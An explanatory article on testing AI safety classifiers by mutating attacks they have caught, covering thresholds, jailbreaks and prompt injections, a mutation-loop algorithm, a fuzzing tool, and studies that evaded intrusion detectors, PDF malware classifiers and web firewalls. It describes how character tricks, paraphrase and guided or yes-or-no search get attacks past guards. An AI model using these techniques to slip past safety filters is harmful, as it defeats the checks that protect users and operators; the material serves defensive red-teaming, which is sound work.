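# Testing a safety classifier by mutating the attacks it has caught

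## What a safety classifier decides and how it can be wrong

A safety classifier, or guard, is a program that reads the text going into or out of an AI model and labels it as allowed or blocked. One way to test a guard is to collect attacks it has caught, alter them automatically in ways that should keep their harmful purpose, and resubmit them. The share of altered attacks that get through shows how much the guard's decisions depend on the exact wording it has seen.

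Companies put guards around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users can still get harmful material out of models trained to be safe. Many guards are language models themselves. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) lists Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which the two companies built by retraining their Llama and Granite models to sort text. Other companies offer guards as online services, such as Model Armor, which Google Cloud sells to businesses that build their own AI applications.

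### Where the guard sits

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes two checks on each exchange. Model Armor inspects the user's prompt before the language model receives it, and inspects the model's response before the user sees it. Google Cloud recommends that operators configure the two checks separately because they look for different things. The input check looks for malicious instructions and for sensitive data that someone is uploading, while the output check looks for leaked data, harmful content and dangerous links.

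An input guard reads only the prompt, while an output guard can read more, depending on its design. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used to run an output guard that read only the model's answer, but some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, an "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt first and then reads the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing.

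A guard is separate from the language model, which developers also train to decline harmful requests. When the model declines, the refusal is text that it writes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guard's operator can update it without retraining anything else. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains how the two kinds of refusal appear to a programmer. If a classifier intervenes, the reply's stop reason field has the value "refusal", whereas Claude's own refusal arrives as an ordinary text response.

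A user may not notice whether the guard blocked an attack or the language model declined it, but anyone measuring the guard has to. If an altered attack passes the guard and the model then declines it, the conversation looks like a successful defence even though the guard missed the attack. A guard can also flag an attack without blocking it. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode, which logs a violation and lets the text continue, and an "inspect and block" mode. Microsoft's documentation for the Prompt Shields guard reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values for the same reason. OpenAI's *Moderation* leaves the next step to the application, which might filter the content, send it to a reviewer or take action against the account. A test of the guard should therefore record the guard's label under stated settings, not what appeared on the screen.

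### From a score to a block

A safety classifier usually derives its label from a numerical score. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the guard assigns a text *x* a score σ(*x*) between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the text is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the guard blocks the text if σ(*x*) reaches τ and allows it otherwise. OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026). Model Armor instead offers three confidence settings.

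A guard can be wrong by letting a harmful text through, which is a false negative, or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false positive. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard blocks, so a recall of 85% means a false-negative rate of 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard blocks. The table gives invented counts for one guard, tested on 200 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages at three thresholds.

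| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Attacks let through (false negatives) | Harmless messages blocked (false positives) | Harmless messages let through | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 9,990 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 100 | 9,900 | 85% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 800 | 9,200 | 95% | 8% |

All three rows use the same guard and the same scores, but different cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 50 more attacks and blocks 90 more harmless messages. Lowering it again, to 0.2, catches only 20 more attacks and blocks another 700 harmless messages. The trade-off commonly worsens in this way because the attacks still missed score much like ordinary text.

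Real traffic makes the trade harsher than the table suggests, because attacks are rare in it. Take a million messages of which 1,000 are attacks, and run this guard at the middle threshold. It blocks 850 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, or nearly twelve innocent users for every attacker. Operators of large services therefore hold false positives far below 1%. Cunningham, Wei and their coauthors set the thresholds of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with a chatbot. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, against 0.38% for an earlier generation of the system. (A flag rate counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the share of harmless queries that the system flagged should be lower still.)

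Google Cloud describes the same trade-off. Model Armor's "High" setting flags only near-certain violations, so it has a very low risk of false positives and suits services that prioritize uninterrupted use. "Low and above" flags text with even a slight sign of a violation. Google Cloud considers that setting potentially suitable for detecting attacks on the model, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm, but still advises starting with "High" or "Medium and above". Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* gives reported false positives as the reason for version 4 of the filters, released on September 18, 2026. The pressure to reduce false positives probably arises because customers complain when a harmless message is blocked, while a missed attack may go unnoticed.

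*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) traces many false positives to guards that react to alarming words regardless of context. Such a guard would block a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It could also produce false negatives, because an attacker can leave the alarming words out.

Because operators run guards at such low false-positive rates, an average accuracy figure can mislead them badly. Na compared a small guard that outputs only a label with a larger one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Over a set of public benchmarks, their scores on F1, which combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct, were about 83 and 82 out of 100. When Na set each guard's threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 44.8% for the small guard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard.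 A threshold cannot separate two texts that have the same score, and Na attributes the gap to scores that cluster near 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case, a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at one end of the range or the other.

A statement that a guard "catches" an attack is incomplete without the threshold. The guard in the table catches an attack that scores 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5, but misses it if the threshold is 0.9. In any test that starts from caught attacks, moving the threshold changes both which attacks are in the starting set and how far an altered version's score has to fall for it to get through.

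### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

These guards face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, someone, normally the user, tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or giving the model a persona that supposedly has no rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and that user is often the victim.

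Vendors use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. Google Cloud defines prompt injection as special commands within the text input that trick the model, regardless of who wrote them, and Microsoft describes its jailbreak filter as a defence against "User Prompt injection attacks". Microsoft does, however, clearly distinguish "user prompt attacks", which the user makes through the prompt, from "document attacks", which a third party makes through outside content. Its Prompt Shields scans for document attacks in the user's input and in the results from tools, which are the searches and other programs that a model can call.

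A jailbreak usually contains a forbidden request that a guard can in principle find, but an injected instruction may look ordinary. In one of Microsoft's examples, a line in a document asks for a particular announcement on the company's blog. A press officer might type much the same sentence for good reasons. It is an attack here because it arrived inside a document that the model was only supposed to read. A guard that receives the text without its origin lacks the most useful evidence for identifying the attack.

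Model Armor has one filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections and others for harmful subject matter such as hate speech or dangerous goods. It may block a disguised request because of the disguise or because of the topic, so a change that removes one signal can leave the other in place. Google Cloud says that Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately, without using the rest of the conversation, and does not decode encoded text. Lowering the threshold therefore does little to catch an encoded request or one that becomes harmful only across several messages.

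### Why a test-set score says little about altered attacks

Developers normally report a guard's recall on a fixed collection of attacks. For example, *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on the 2025 release of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small open guard against jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports that the guard detected 97.5% of the attacks in a proprietary dataset with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Meta says it trained the guard on a large corpus of known vulnerabilities. The 97.5% may accurately estimate how often Prompt Guard 2 recognises attacks like those in that dataset, but it doesn't measure how often the guard stops an attacker who can reword a blocked message and try again until one version passes.

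Perfect recall on known harmful examples does not guarantee that a guard will catch similar texts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic" method that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. The guard then has 100% recall on that collection by construction. If the lowest score is 0.31, however, a new wording of one of those examples that scores 0.30 goes through.

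A classifier's scores can change a good deal when the text changes, even with no attacker involved. She, Peterson and their coauthors took 6,795 harmful queries and added to each the five Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked most relevant, as many applications do to give a model background facts. The passages were harmless, and the queries stayed as harmful as before. Across five guards, the added passages reversed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on prompts. In 72% of those reversals, the guard let through a harmful query that it had previously caught. For guards that check responses, the added passages reversed 8.4% of verdicts.

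A published score also goes out of date when the classifier is updated. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a new model for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections in May 2026 and another version of the filters in September. Customers who choose the "Stable" option move to newer versions automatically, so a recall figure from April describes a version that many of them no longer run.

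Even trivial deliberate changes can do more damage than stray Wikipedia passages. Bassani and Sanchez found that Llama Guard 3 8B, then the most downloaded open guard, missed one of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. It missed 20 when they put typos in the keywords and counted a prompt as missed if any kind of typo got it past the guard.

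## The loop: catch, mutate, retest

In Bassani and Sanchez's typo test, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 20 prompts with misspelled words, but it had caught at least 19 of them when the words were spelled correctly. A mutation loop automates this comparison, using more kinds of alteration and making more attempts at each attack.

### The algorithm

The original attack text is the seed. A mutation operator is a rule or model that alters a text, for example by misspelling words or paraphrasing whole sentences, and is meant to keep its harmful purpose. The altered text is a mutant. The loop takes a guard, a collection of seeds and a set of operators, and runs as follows.

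1. Submit every seed to the guard unaltered. Keep the guard's version, settings and threshold the same for the whole test.
2. Set aside the seeds that the guard lets through, which are the seed misses. The ones it blocks are the caught seeds.
3. Apply a mutation operator to a caught seed, and record the operator and its random seed.
4. Submit the mutant. If the guard lets it through, it is an evasion.
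5. Check separately that the evasion is still a harmful request or a working attack. If it is, count it as a valid evasion.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget for that seed runs out, then go on to the next caught seed.

In pseudocode:

```
for seed in seeds:
    if guard(seed) == ALLOW:
        seed_misses.add(seed)
        continue                      # report it, don't mutate it
    for i in 1..budget:
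        operator = choose_operator()
        r = new_random_seed()
        mutant = operator(seed, r)
        if guard(mutant) == ALLOW:
            valid = still_an_attack(mutant, seed)
            evasions.add(seed, operator, r, mutant, valid)
```

The random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, and it is unrelated to the attack seeds. Running the same operator on the same text with the same random seed should reproduce the mutant. Saving the mutant's text along with the random seed is safer, because a language model used as an operator may word its output differently the next time.

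Step 5 can greatly change the result. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues ran a similar loop on refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, 2026). They made 1,836 mutants from 97 unsafe prompts and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the mutant. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them.

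Step 2 separates the guard's failures on mutants of attacks it caught from its failures on the original attacks. The guard in the earlier table caught 170 of 200 attacks at its middle threshold. If a tester makes ten mutants of each caught seed and 85 of the 1,700 get through, the miss rate is 5%. If the tester also made ten mutants of each of the 30 missed seeds, most of those 300 would probably get through. If 270 did, the total would rise to 355 out of 2,000, or about 18%, and most of those misses would come from attacks the guard had never recognised.

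The tester still reports seed misses, which are arguably the worse failure because an attacker can use them unchanged. But if a mutant of a missed seed also gets through, the tester learns nothing about the alteration, so they use the testing budget elsewhere.

### One implementation: ContinuousFuzzer

Anulum's *Continuous Guard Fuzzing* documents a small version of the loop, the ContinuousFuzzer in the Python package Director-AI. (Fuzzing means feeding a program many random or altered inputs to find the ones it mishandles.) The tester supplies a function that takes a text and returns "true" if the guard flags it as an attack, so the fuzzer can be connected to any guard. The fuzzer also takes a list of attacks that the guard should flag, and the package includes a default list.

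The fuzzer has seven built-in operators. Six change individual characters by varying the capitals, adding stray spaces, inserting invisible characters, swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet or for digits, and doubling some letters. The seventh inserts the kind of marker that separates the parts of a chat. None rewords a sentence, but a tester can add operators that do.

By default, the fuzzer runs 25 rounds per seed, then returns a report with six fields. The table shows example values for an invented run on 20 seeds, assuming each round produces one mutant.

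| Field | Content | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| `seeds_tested` | Number of seeds in the list | 20 |
| `seed_misses` | Seeds that the guard failed to flag unaltered | 2 |
| `mutations_run` | Number of mutants tested | 450 |
| `bypasses` | Each mutant that the guard missed, with its seed and operator | 3 |
| `operators_used` | Operators that the run applied | all seven |
| `ok` | True only if there were no bypasses and no seed misses | False |

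The 450 mutants come from the 18 caught seeds. Anulum's advice on the other two is to fix the baseline first.

The `ok` field lets the fuzzer act as a release gate. Software teams commonly run automatic checks whenever someone changes the code, and Anulum suggests adding the fuzzer to them so that the build fails whenever `ok` is false. This rule is strict, and more rounds make it stricter. If outcomes are independent, a guard that catches every seed but lets through one mutant in a thousand has about a 36% chance of failing with 450 mutants and about a 59% chance with twice as many rounds, so a pass is hard to interpret without knowing the number of rounds.

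ContinuousFuzzer has no equivalent of step 5. Anulum describes the operators as leaving the intent readable to a human, and the report counts every mutant that gets through as a bypass. Randomised capitals rarely make a message unreadable, but many stray characters might, so someone should read the bypasses before counting them as faults in the guard.

### Blind and guided search

The function ContinuousFuzzer calls returns only true or false, so the fuzzer can't distinguish a mutant that nearly got through from one the guard blocked with complete confidence. Blind mutation chooses alterations without using the guard's responses. A guided search uses the guard's score σ to decide what to alter next.

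Suppose a guard has a threshold of 0.5 and gives a seed a score of 0.98. Three mutants of the seed score 0.97, 0.80 and 0.99, so the guard blocks them all. A blind test records the blocks and keeps making mutants in the same way. A guided search would pick the mutant that scored 0.80 and alter it again. If the next version scores 0.66 and the one after that 0.48, the search has found an evasion that needed three alterations together. A blind test can also stack alterations, but it would have to find that combination by chance.

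With blind mutation, a tester can prepare the mutants once and use the same set to compare several guards, or the old and new versions of one guard, fairly. It also comes closer to measuring ordinary brittleness. Moshood and colleagues generated their prompts independently of the models' responses because they wanted to know whether behaviour stayed consistent under varied wording, not to optimise an attack. A guided search tailors its mutants to one guard, so the share that gets through mostly reflects how well the search works. Guided search is the better choice when the question is whether any evasion exists within the budget.

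Computer security researchers worked with both kinds of search long before companies added safeguards to chatbots. Three of their studies show how much the choice between the two matters.

### Exploits against Snort and RealSecure

In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits* (2004), Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti tested Snort, the leading open-source network intrusion detection system at the time, and RealSecure, a leading commercial one. These systems monitor network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a signature, which is a stored description of a known attack.

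The seeds were ten publicly available exploits, each targeting a particular flaw in a server program. The mutation operators changed how the network carried an attack, how its commands were worded, or how its code was encoded. The researchers launched the mutants at vulnerable machines on an isolated network, where a successful exploit would send back a message or create a file. They discarded the mutants that no longer worked, so every evasion they counted came from a working attack.

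Snort and RealSecure both detected all ten exploits in their original form. Mutants of six then got past Snort, and mutants of nine got past RealSecure.

These figures count exploits that had at least one mutant evade detection. The program could make about a hundred mutants of some exploits and several hundred thousand of others, and the researchers stopped testing an exploit as soon as one mutant got through, so they don't know what share of mutants evade detection. They warn against using the results to rank the two systems.

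RealSecure may not have had nine separate faults. In five of the nine cases, the key alteration was a stray carriage return, which the servers tolerated and RealSecure handled badly. This is a good reason to record the operator with each evasion.

Both systems also missed variations on a known evasion technique. A tool from 2000 hid attacks by inserting a certain sequence of control characters, and both vendors claimed that their products removed such characters. The products removed that exact sequence but let through others with the same effect. The testing group NSS had recently tried many of the same techniques on similar versions of Snort and RealSecure and judged both to be quite resistant to evasion. Vigna and colleagues credit their different result to automation, since a program can try combinations of alterations that nobody would try by hand.

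### Evolved PDF malware

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, targeted two machine-learning classifiers that detect malicious PDF files: Hidost and an open-source reimplementation of PDFrate. These resemble today's guards more closely than intrusion signatures do, because they learn from examples and produce a score instead of applying fixed rules. Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion, and in the most aggressive attack they could think of, its misses rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000 malicious files.

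Xu, Qi and Evans began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and ended with 500 seeds. They lost most of the files because their test environment could not reproduce the malicious behaviour. Of the 1,384 that remained, PDFrate caught 1,378 and Hidost only 502, and the 500 seeds are the files that both caught. Hidost missed the other 882, nearly two-thirds of the working malware, before the search started. The researchers had already rewritten the files with a PDF tool, which may explain some of the misses. Seed misses need their own line in the results because the success rate on the 500 seeds leaves them out.

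The search imitated evolution. In each generation, it made 48 variants by deleting parts of the file, inserting parts from harmless PDFs, or replacing parts of the file with parts from harmless PDFs. The classifier scored each variant, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) opened it in a PDF reader to check whether it still contacted the same internet addresses as the original. The search ranked variants that had stopped working last and built the next generation mainly from the working variants that the classifier scored as most harmless. If it had not succeeded, the search stopped after 20 generations, or 960 variants.

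The researchers found a working evasion of both classifiers for every one of the 500 seeds, but not always within 960 variants. When a search failed, they ran it again, starting from sequences of alterations used in earlier searches, including those that had succeeded on other seeds. This took four rounds for PDFrate and two for Hidost, so the hardest seeds had several times the nominal budget. Even so, on one desktop computer, the experiment took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Most of that time was spent running the sandbox. Someone testing a text guard should likewise expect judging to take most of the time if a person or a large language model has to judge each mutant.

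Xu and colleagues also worked out why PDFrate failed. One malicious file had a score of 0.998, above the threshold of 0.5. After the search added some harmless pages, the score fell to 0.43, although the file's malicious behavior hadn't changed. The number of fonts mattered most. Most of the malware in PDFrate's training data had no fonts because its writers hadn't included any text, and PDFrate had come to rely on this incidental feature. A text guard that has learned to associate attacks with certain phrases can fail in the same way.

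### WAF-A-MoLE and web firewalls

*WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020) compared guided and blind search by testing them against web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. The attacks were SQL injections, in which someone types database commands into a field such as a login form, hoping the site's database will run them.

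SQL, the language of those commands, has formal rules, so the researchers could choose seven operators that leave a command's effect unchanged, and they didn't need a sandbox. For example, SQL ignores capitalisation and comments, and the same number can be written in more than one notation. An operator that paraphrases an English request, however, may change its meaning.

WAF-A-MoLE keeps its candidates in a queue, with the lowest-scoring one at the front. In each round it takes that candidate, makes several mutants of it, scores them, and adds the ones that score lower than their parent to the queue. It stops when a mutant's score drops to the threshold. Earlier candidates stay in the queue, so the search can return to one of them if new mutants stop scoring lower.

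The researchers used their own dataset to train nine classifiers. On a separate test set, the classifiers' recall ranged from 96.7% to 98.8%. The experiment used a single seed, which every classifier had flagged with 100% confidence. For each classifier, the researchers compared the result of one guided run with the best mutant from 100 blind runs.

The guided search got past all nine classifiers, including one that also blocked nearly every harmless query. The blind runs failed against all four versions of a classifier called SQLiGoT. Its score stayed high after almost any single random change, so the blind runs had very little chance, while the guided search could build on small improvements. A tester who used only blind mutation would have reported SQLiGoT as robust.

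Demetrio and colleagues used one seed and training data they made themselves, which is a thin basis for ranking classifiers. They partly acknowledge this by calling for new experiments on real-world datasets. The contrast between the two searches is more convincing, because both started from the same seed and used the same operators. The search budget can also affect the result. WAF-A-MoLE lets the user limit the number of rounds or the running time, and its documentation warns that some versions of SQLiGoT may take hours to evade. With a ten-minute limit, a classifier could pass even though a longer search would have evaded it.

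### When only allow or block is visible

A guard's developer can always see its scores, but a customer testing a commercial guard may see only whether it allowed or blocked the text. Blind mutation works the same way without scores. Guided search becomes difficult because every blocked mutant gets the same result, with nothing to indicate which one to pursue.

Xu, Qi and Evans thought that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible. They doubted that it would protect a weak classifier for long, partly because an attacker could practise on a different one. In their own data, the variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds. (The reverse was true for only two.)

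A year later, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) showed in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* that a search doesn't need the classifier's scores. Their search used only yes-or-no answers. It estimated progress by comparing how many random changes a file could take before it stopped working with how many it needed before the classifier accepted it. With the same 500 seeds, it evaded both classifiers every time. Finding an evasion of Hidost took 5 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 hours for a blind search.

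Dang and colleagues then made the classifiers stricter and limited each search to 2,500 queries. At Hidost's strictest setting, their method still succeeded on 62% of the seeds, while the 2016 method, which had access to the scores, succeeded on 50%. They had switched off the 2016 method's reuse of earlier successes, so the comparison somewhat understates what that method can do.

When a guard's score is hidden, it therefore makes more sense to plan for more queries than to settle for blind mutation. The method also requires repeatedly checking whether the altered attack still works, which is harder for text than for PDFs. A sandbox can check a PDF automatically, but checking a reworded request requires a judge reliable enough to use thousands of times.

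### How this differs from mutation testing

Software engineers use the term "mutation testing" for something else. They make small deliberate errors in a program, such as changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and run the program's tests on each faulty copy. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to detect the error, and the engineers write more. The technique measures the quality of the tests and requires access to the program's code.

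The loop alters the attacks, not the guard, so it works on a guard whose code only the company can see. In 2004, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti distinguished this method from mutation testing, which deliberately breaks the program under test, whereas a mutant exploit has to keep working. They were answering the objection that the two methods look alike if one regards the detector as a set of tests and the attack as the program. The term is still used loosely, and Moshood, Bolante and their coauthors call their method mutation testing even though they alter only prompts.

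Metamorphic testing is more closely related. It is useful when engineers can't specify the correct output for every input but know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For a guard, an edit that preserves a text's meaning should also preserve its label.

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to software that filters abuse, spam and pornography from social media. Annotators read 2,000 real messages and judged 1,476 toxic, including 121 whose writers had apparently disguised them to get past a filter. The researchers derived their operators, eleven kinds of alteration in English and Chinese, from those disguises. They reported error rates of up to 83.9% for Google's moderation software, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's.

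### What to do with the finds

The simplest use of a valid evasion is as a regression case, a stored test that developers rerun on every new version of the guard to check that an old fault has not returned. ContinuousFuzzer's bypass records suit this because they contain the mutant's text. Developers should leave out evasions that failed the validity check, because including them would push the guard to block garbled or harmless text.

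Regression cases become less useful for measuring robustness once developers have used them to improve the classifier. A fuzzer with a fixed random seed has the same problem, since it produces the same mutants for every release. A sensible routine is to rerun the stored cases and then test a new batch of mutants generated with a different random seed.

Developers can also add the evasions to the guard's training data. When Wang and colleagues did this with a moderation model, its error rate on altered texts dropped to between 0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy on the original test set held up. The improvement is large, but it applies to the kinds of alteration their tool makes. The same approach worked on audio in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025), where a fifth of the data was enough to make the models much more robust, though their performance dipped by an amount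 the researchers considered acceptable.

*PromptSleuth* (2025) reports a less successful case. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 originally missed 177 malicious prompts in a test collection. After the researchers trained it further on that collection, it classified every prompt there correctly. They then changed the content of the attacks but kept the underlying structure, and the retrained guard missed 85 out of 100, so its perfect score on the collection was almost no guide to how it would handle new attacks.

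Retraining on many disguised attacks may also make the guard block harmless messages with the same surface features, such as typos or unusual spacing. If a company retrains automatically on whatever its users submit, attackers can submit misleading examples. Xu, Qi and Evans warn of this danger, which they call poisoning.

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk abstract about building a prompt classifier, describes a procedure that addresses these risks. Automated agents attack the live classifier, and the developers feed back the verified failures and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. They release the new version only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

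Suppose a guard has 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Its developers retrain it on 40 valid evasions. The new version blocks all 40 with no loss of recall, but its false-positive rate rises to 1.4%. In a million messages of which 1,000 are attacks, it would block about 4,000 more harmless ones than before. If the gate limits the false-positive rate to 1%, the old version stays in service while the developers add more harmless examples to the training data and retrain.

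## Whether a mutated attack is still an attack

Mutating an attack can make it harmless, and a classifier that lets a harmless text through has made no mistake, so a tester has to check which mutants are still harmful. The researchers who altered network exploits and PDF malware could check by running them. A harmful request in words is harder to check, because the harm depends on what a reader would understand and what a model would answer.

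Requests to coding agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) come closest to malware in this respect. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) pairs each altered instruction with a private test for a particular harmful outcome. Annotators still have to judge the wording, including whether the altered instruction keeps the original goal and whether a real user might write it.

### Three standards of validity

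Suppose a bakery's chatbot knows the secret recipe for the house lemon cake, and a guard blocks requests for it. The guard blocks the seed, "Give me the recipe for the house lemon cake," but lets through all the mutants in this table.

| Mutant | Does a reader see the same intent? | Does the model understand the request? | Does the user get the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about the house lemon cake." | No | No, because the request is gone | No |
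| The seed with so many stray characters that only a patient person can read it | Yes | No | No |
| The seed in a code that the model can decode | Not without decoding it | Yes | Yes |
| "How do you make the house lemon cake?" | Yes | Yes | No, the model declines |
| "What goes into the house lemon cake, and how long does it bake?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each column is a possible standard of validity. The first mutant fails all three, so the guard correctly allowed it. The coded mutant shows that the standards don't run in order from weakest to strictest, since a model can understand a text that means nothing to a person at first sight.

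In a test of the guard alone, the fourth mutant should count as a valid evasion, because the model, not the guard, refused the request. Only a test of the whole protected system should require that the user obtain the recipe.

People also disagree about what counts as success against the whole system. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts a model's answers into five groups: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. If a chatbot invents a lemon cake recipe, its answer is incorrect, but a hurried judge could easily mistake it for a success. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. Every attack they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

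Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, break an answer into steps and check that the steps are correct. Many supposed successes fail this check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead counts an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Both definitions are defensible, but success rates based on one can't be compared with rates based on the other.

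Whether a prompt injection counts as an attack also depends on where the text appears. Biswas (2026) discarded two early measurements in *Confidently Wrong*, a study of injection detectors, for related reasons. One tested the injected instructions alone, without a surrounding document. The other included instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, that a detector is arguably right to pass. This second problem is in the seeds, so comparing a mutant with its seed can't reveal it.

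### How the available checks go wrong

The check that takes the least computation measures similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 meaning identical, and the tester rejects mutants that score below a chosen minimum. But texts about the same subject can score high while asking for different things. If the original request is "Give me the recipe for the house lemon cake", the mutant "Don't give me the recipe for the house lemon cake" would probably pass. The check might also reject "I'd love to make what you had in the window on Sunday", although the baker would know what the customer wanted. Indirect phrasings of attacks written by hand can be wrongly rejected in the same way.

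A judge model can do better, because the tester can ask it directly whether the mutant keeps the seed's intent, but its answers can be unreliable. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human reviewers on 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderation system. The reviewers found 356 of the posts still harmful, and the judge rejected 128 of those. It also accepted 44 of the 82 that the reviewers considered harmless. It agreed with the reviewers on 61% of the posts, whereas accepting every post would have matched them on 81%.

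Jian and colleagues conclude that their judge gives a conservative count because it wrongly rejected more posts than it wrongly accepted, but that result depends on the mix of posts. They aimed to sample equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites, while a real run may contain far more of one kind. About 16% of the posts the judge accepted were harmless, and about 77% of those it rejected were harmful. At those rates, if it accepted 90 of 100 posts, it would wrongly accept about 14 and wrongly reject about 8, so the count would be too high.

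Judges that read the model's answer instead of the mutant vary at least as much. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested several on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A tester who switched judges could report a tenfold change in attack success without any change in the attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer is complete and correctly reflects the malicious intent. By that criterion, nearly half the successes reported by two published evaluation methods were false.

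The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which four judges matched human labels little better than chance. The researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so plain refusals, which are easy to judge, were mostly missing. That makes the test harder than ordinary use, but a mutation loop filters its cases in much the same way, because the judge sees only mutants that got past the guard. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

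Human review is the usual reference for all these comparisons, but people disagree too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers and discussed their disagreements, but still classed 108 of them as ambiguous or partial. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share of unclear answers would be lower in an ordinary sample. Mutants that pass a guard are still likely to include many borderline cases, and a tester should report these separately instead of forcing them into "valid" or "invalid".

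The remaining check is to send the mutant to the protected model. A relevant answer, or a refusal that names the subject, is good evidence that the request is still intelligible to the model. An irrelevant answer is harder to interpret, because the mutant may have lost its meaning or the model's answer may have avoided the request. A tester can tell these cases apart by asking the model to restate the request without carrying it out.

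The result can also depend on the instructions given with the mutant and on how the answer is processed. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of unsafe requests, adds instructions and examples to its encoded requests to help the model understand the task, then decodes the answers before judging them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this procedure decodes every answer, including those the model wrote in plain English. Decoding turns a plain English answer into nonsense, so the judge records that the model did not comply, even if the attack succeeded.

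### Seven operators and four checks in LEST

Moshood and colleagues combined several of these checks in a system called LEST. They took 97 seeds from SORRY-Bench and mutated them with seven operators. They found 312 apparent failures, of which 19 remained after human review. The table shows how many of the flagged and confirmed cases came from each operator, with each mutant counted under the last operator applied to it.

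| Operator | What it alters | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical substitution | Replaces words with related words of the same part of speech | 50 | 4 |
| Modifier insertion | Adds an adjective or adverb | 32 | 3 |
| Deletion | Removes an adjective or adverb | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | Changes "I" to "a person", for example | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | Makes the reverse change | 1 | 0 |
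| Paraphrase | Rewrites the request with a language model | 95 | 8 |
| Fairness mutation | Replaces one identity term with another, such as one nationality with another | 100 | 3 |

LEST picked a prompt at random, applied a random operator and ran the result through four automated checks. A mutant that passed went back into the pool and could be altered again. The checks rejected a mutant in these cases:

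- A model trained to recognise acceptable English sentences gave it a score below 0.5. This removes ungrammatical text.
- Its perplexity was more than twice the seed's. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here the old model GPT-2, so this removes text that has become much less natural.
- Its cosine similarity to the seed was below 0.80. This removes text whose meaning has apparently drifted. LEST skipped this check for fairness mutations, which change the meaning on purpose.
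- Its characters matched those of the seed, or of the prompt it was made from, by more than 95%. This removes near-copies.

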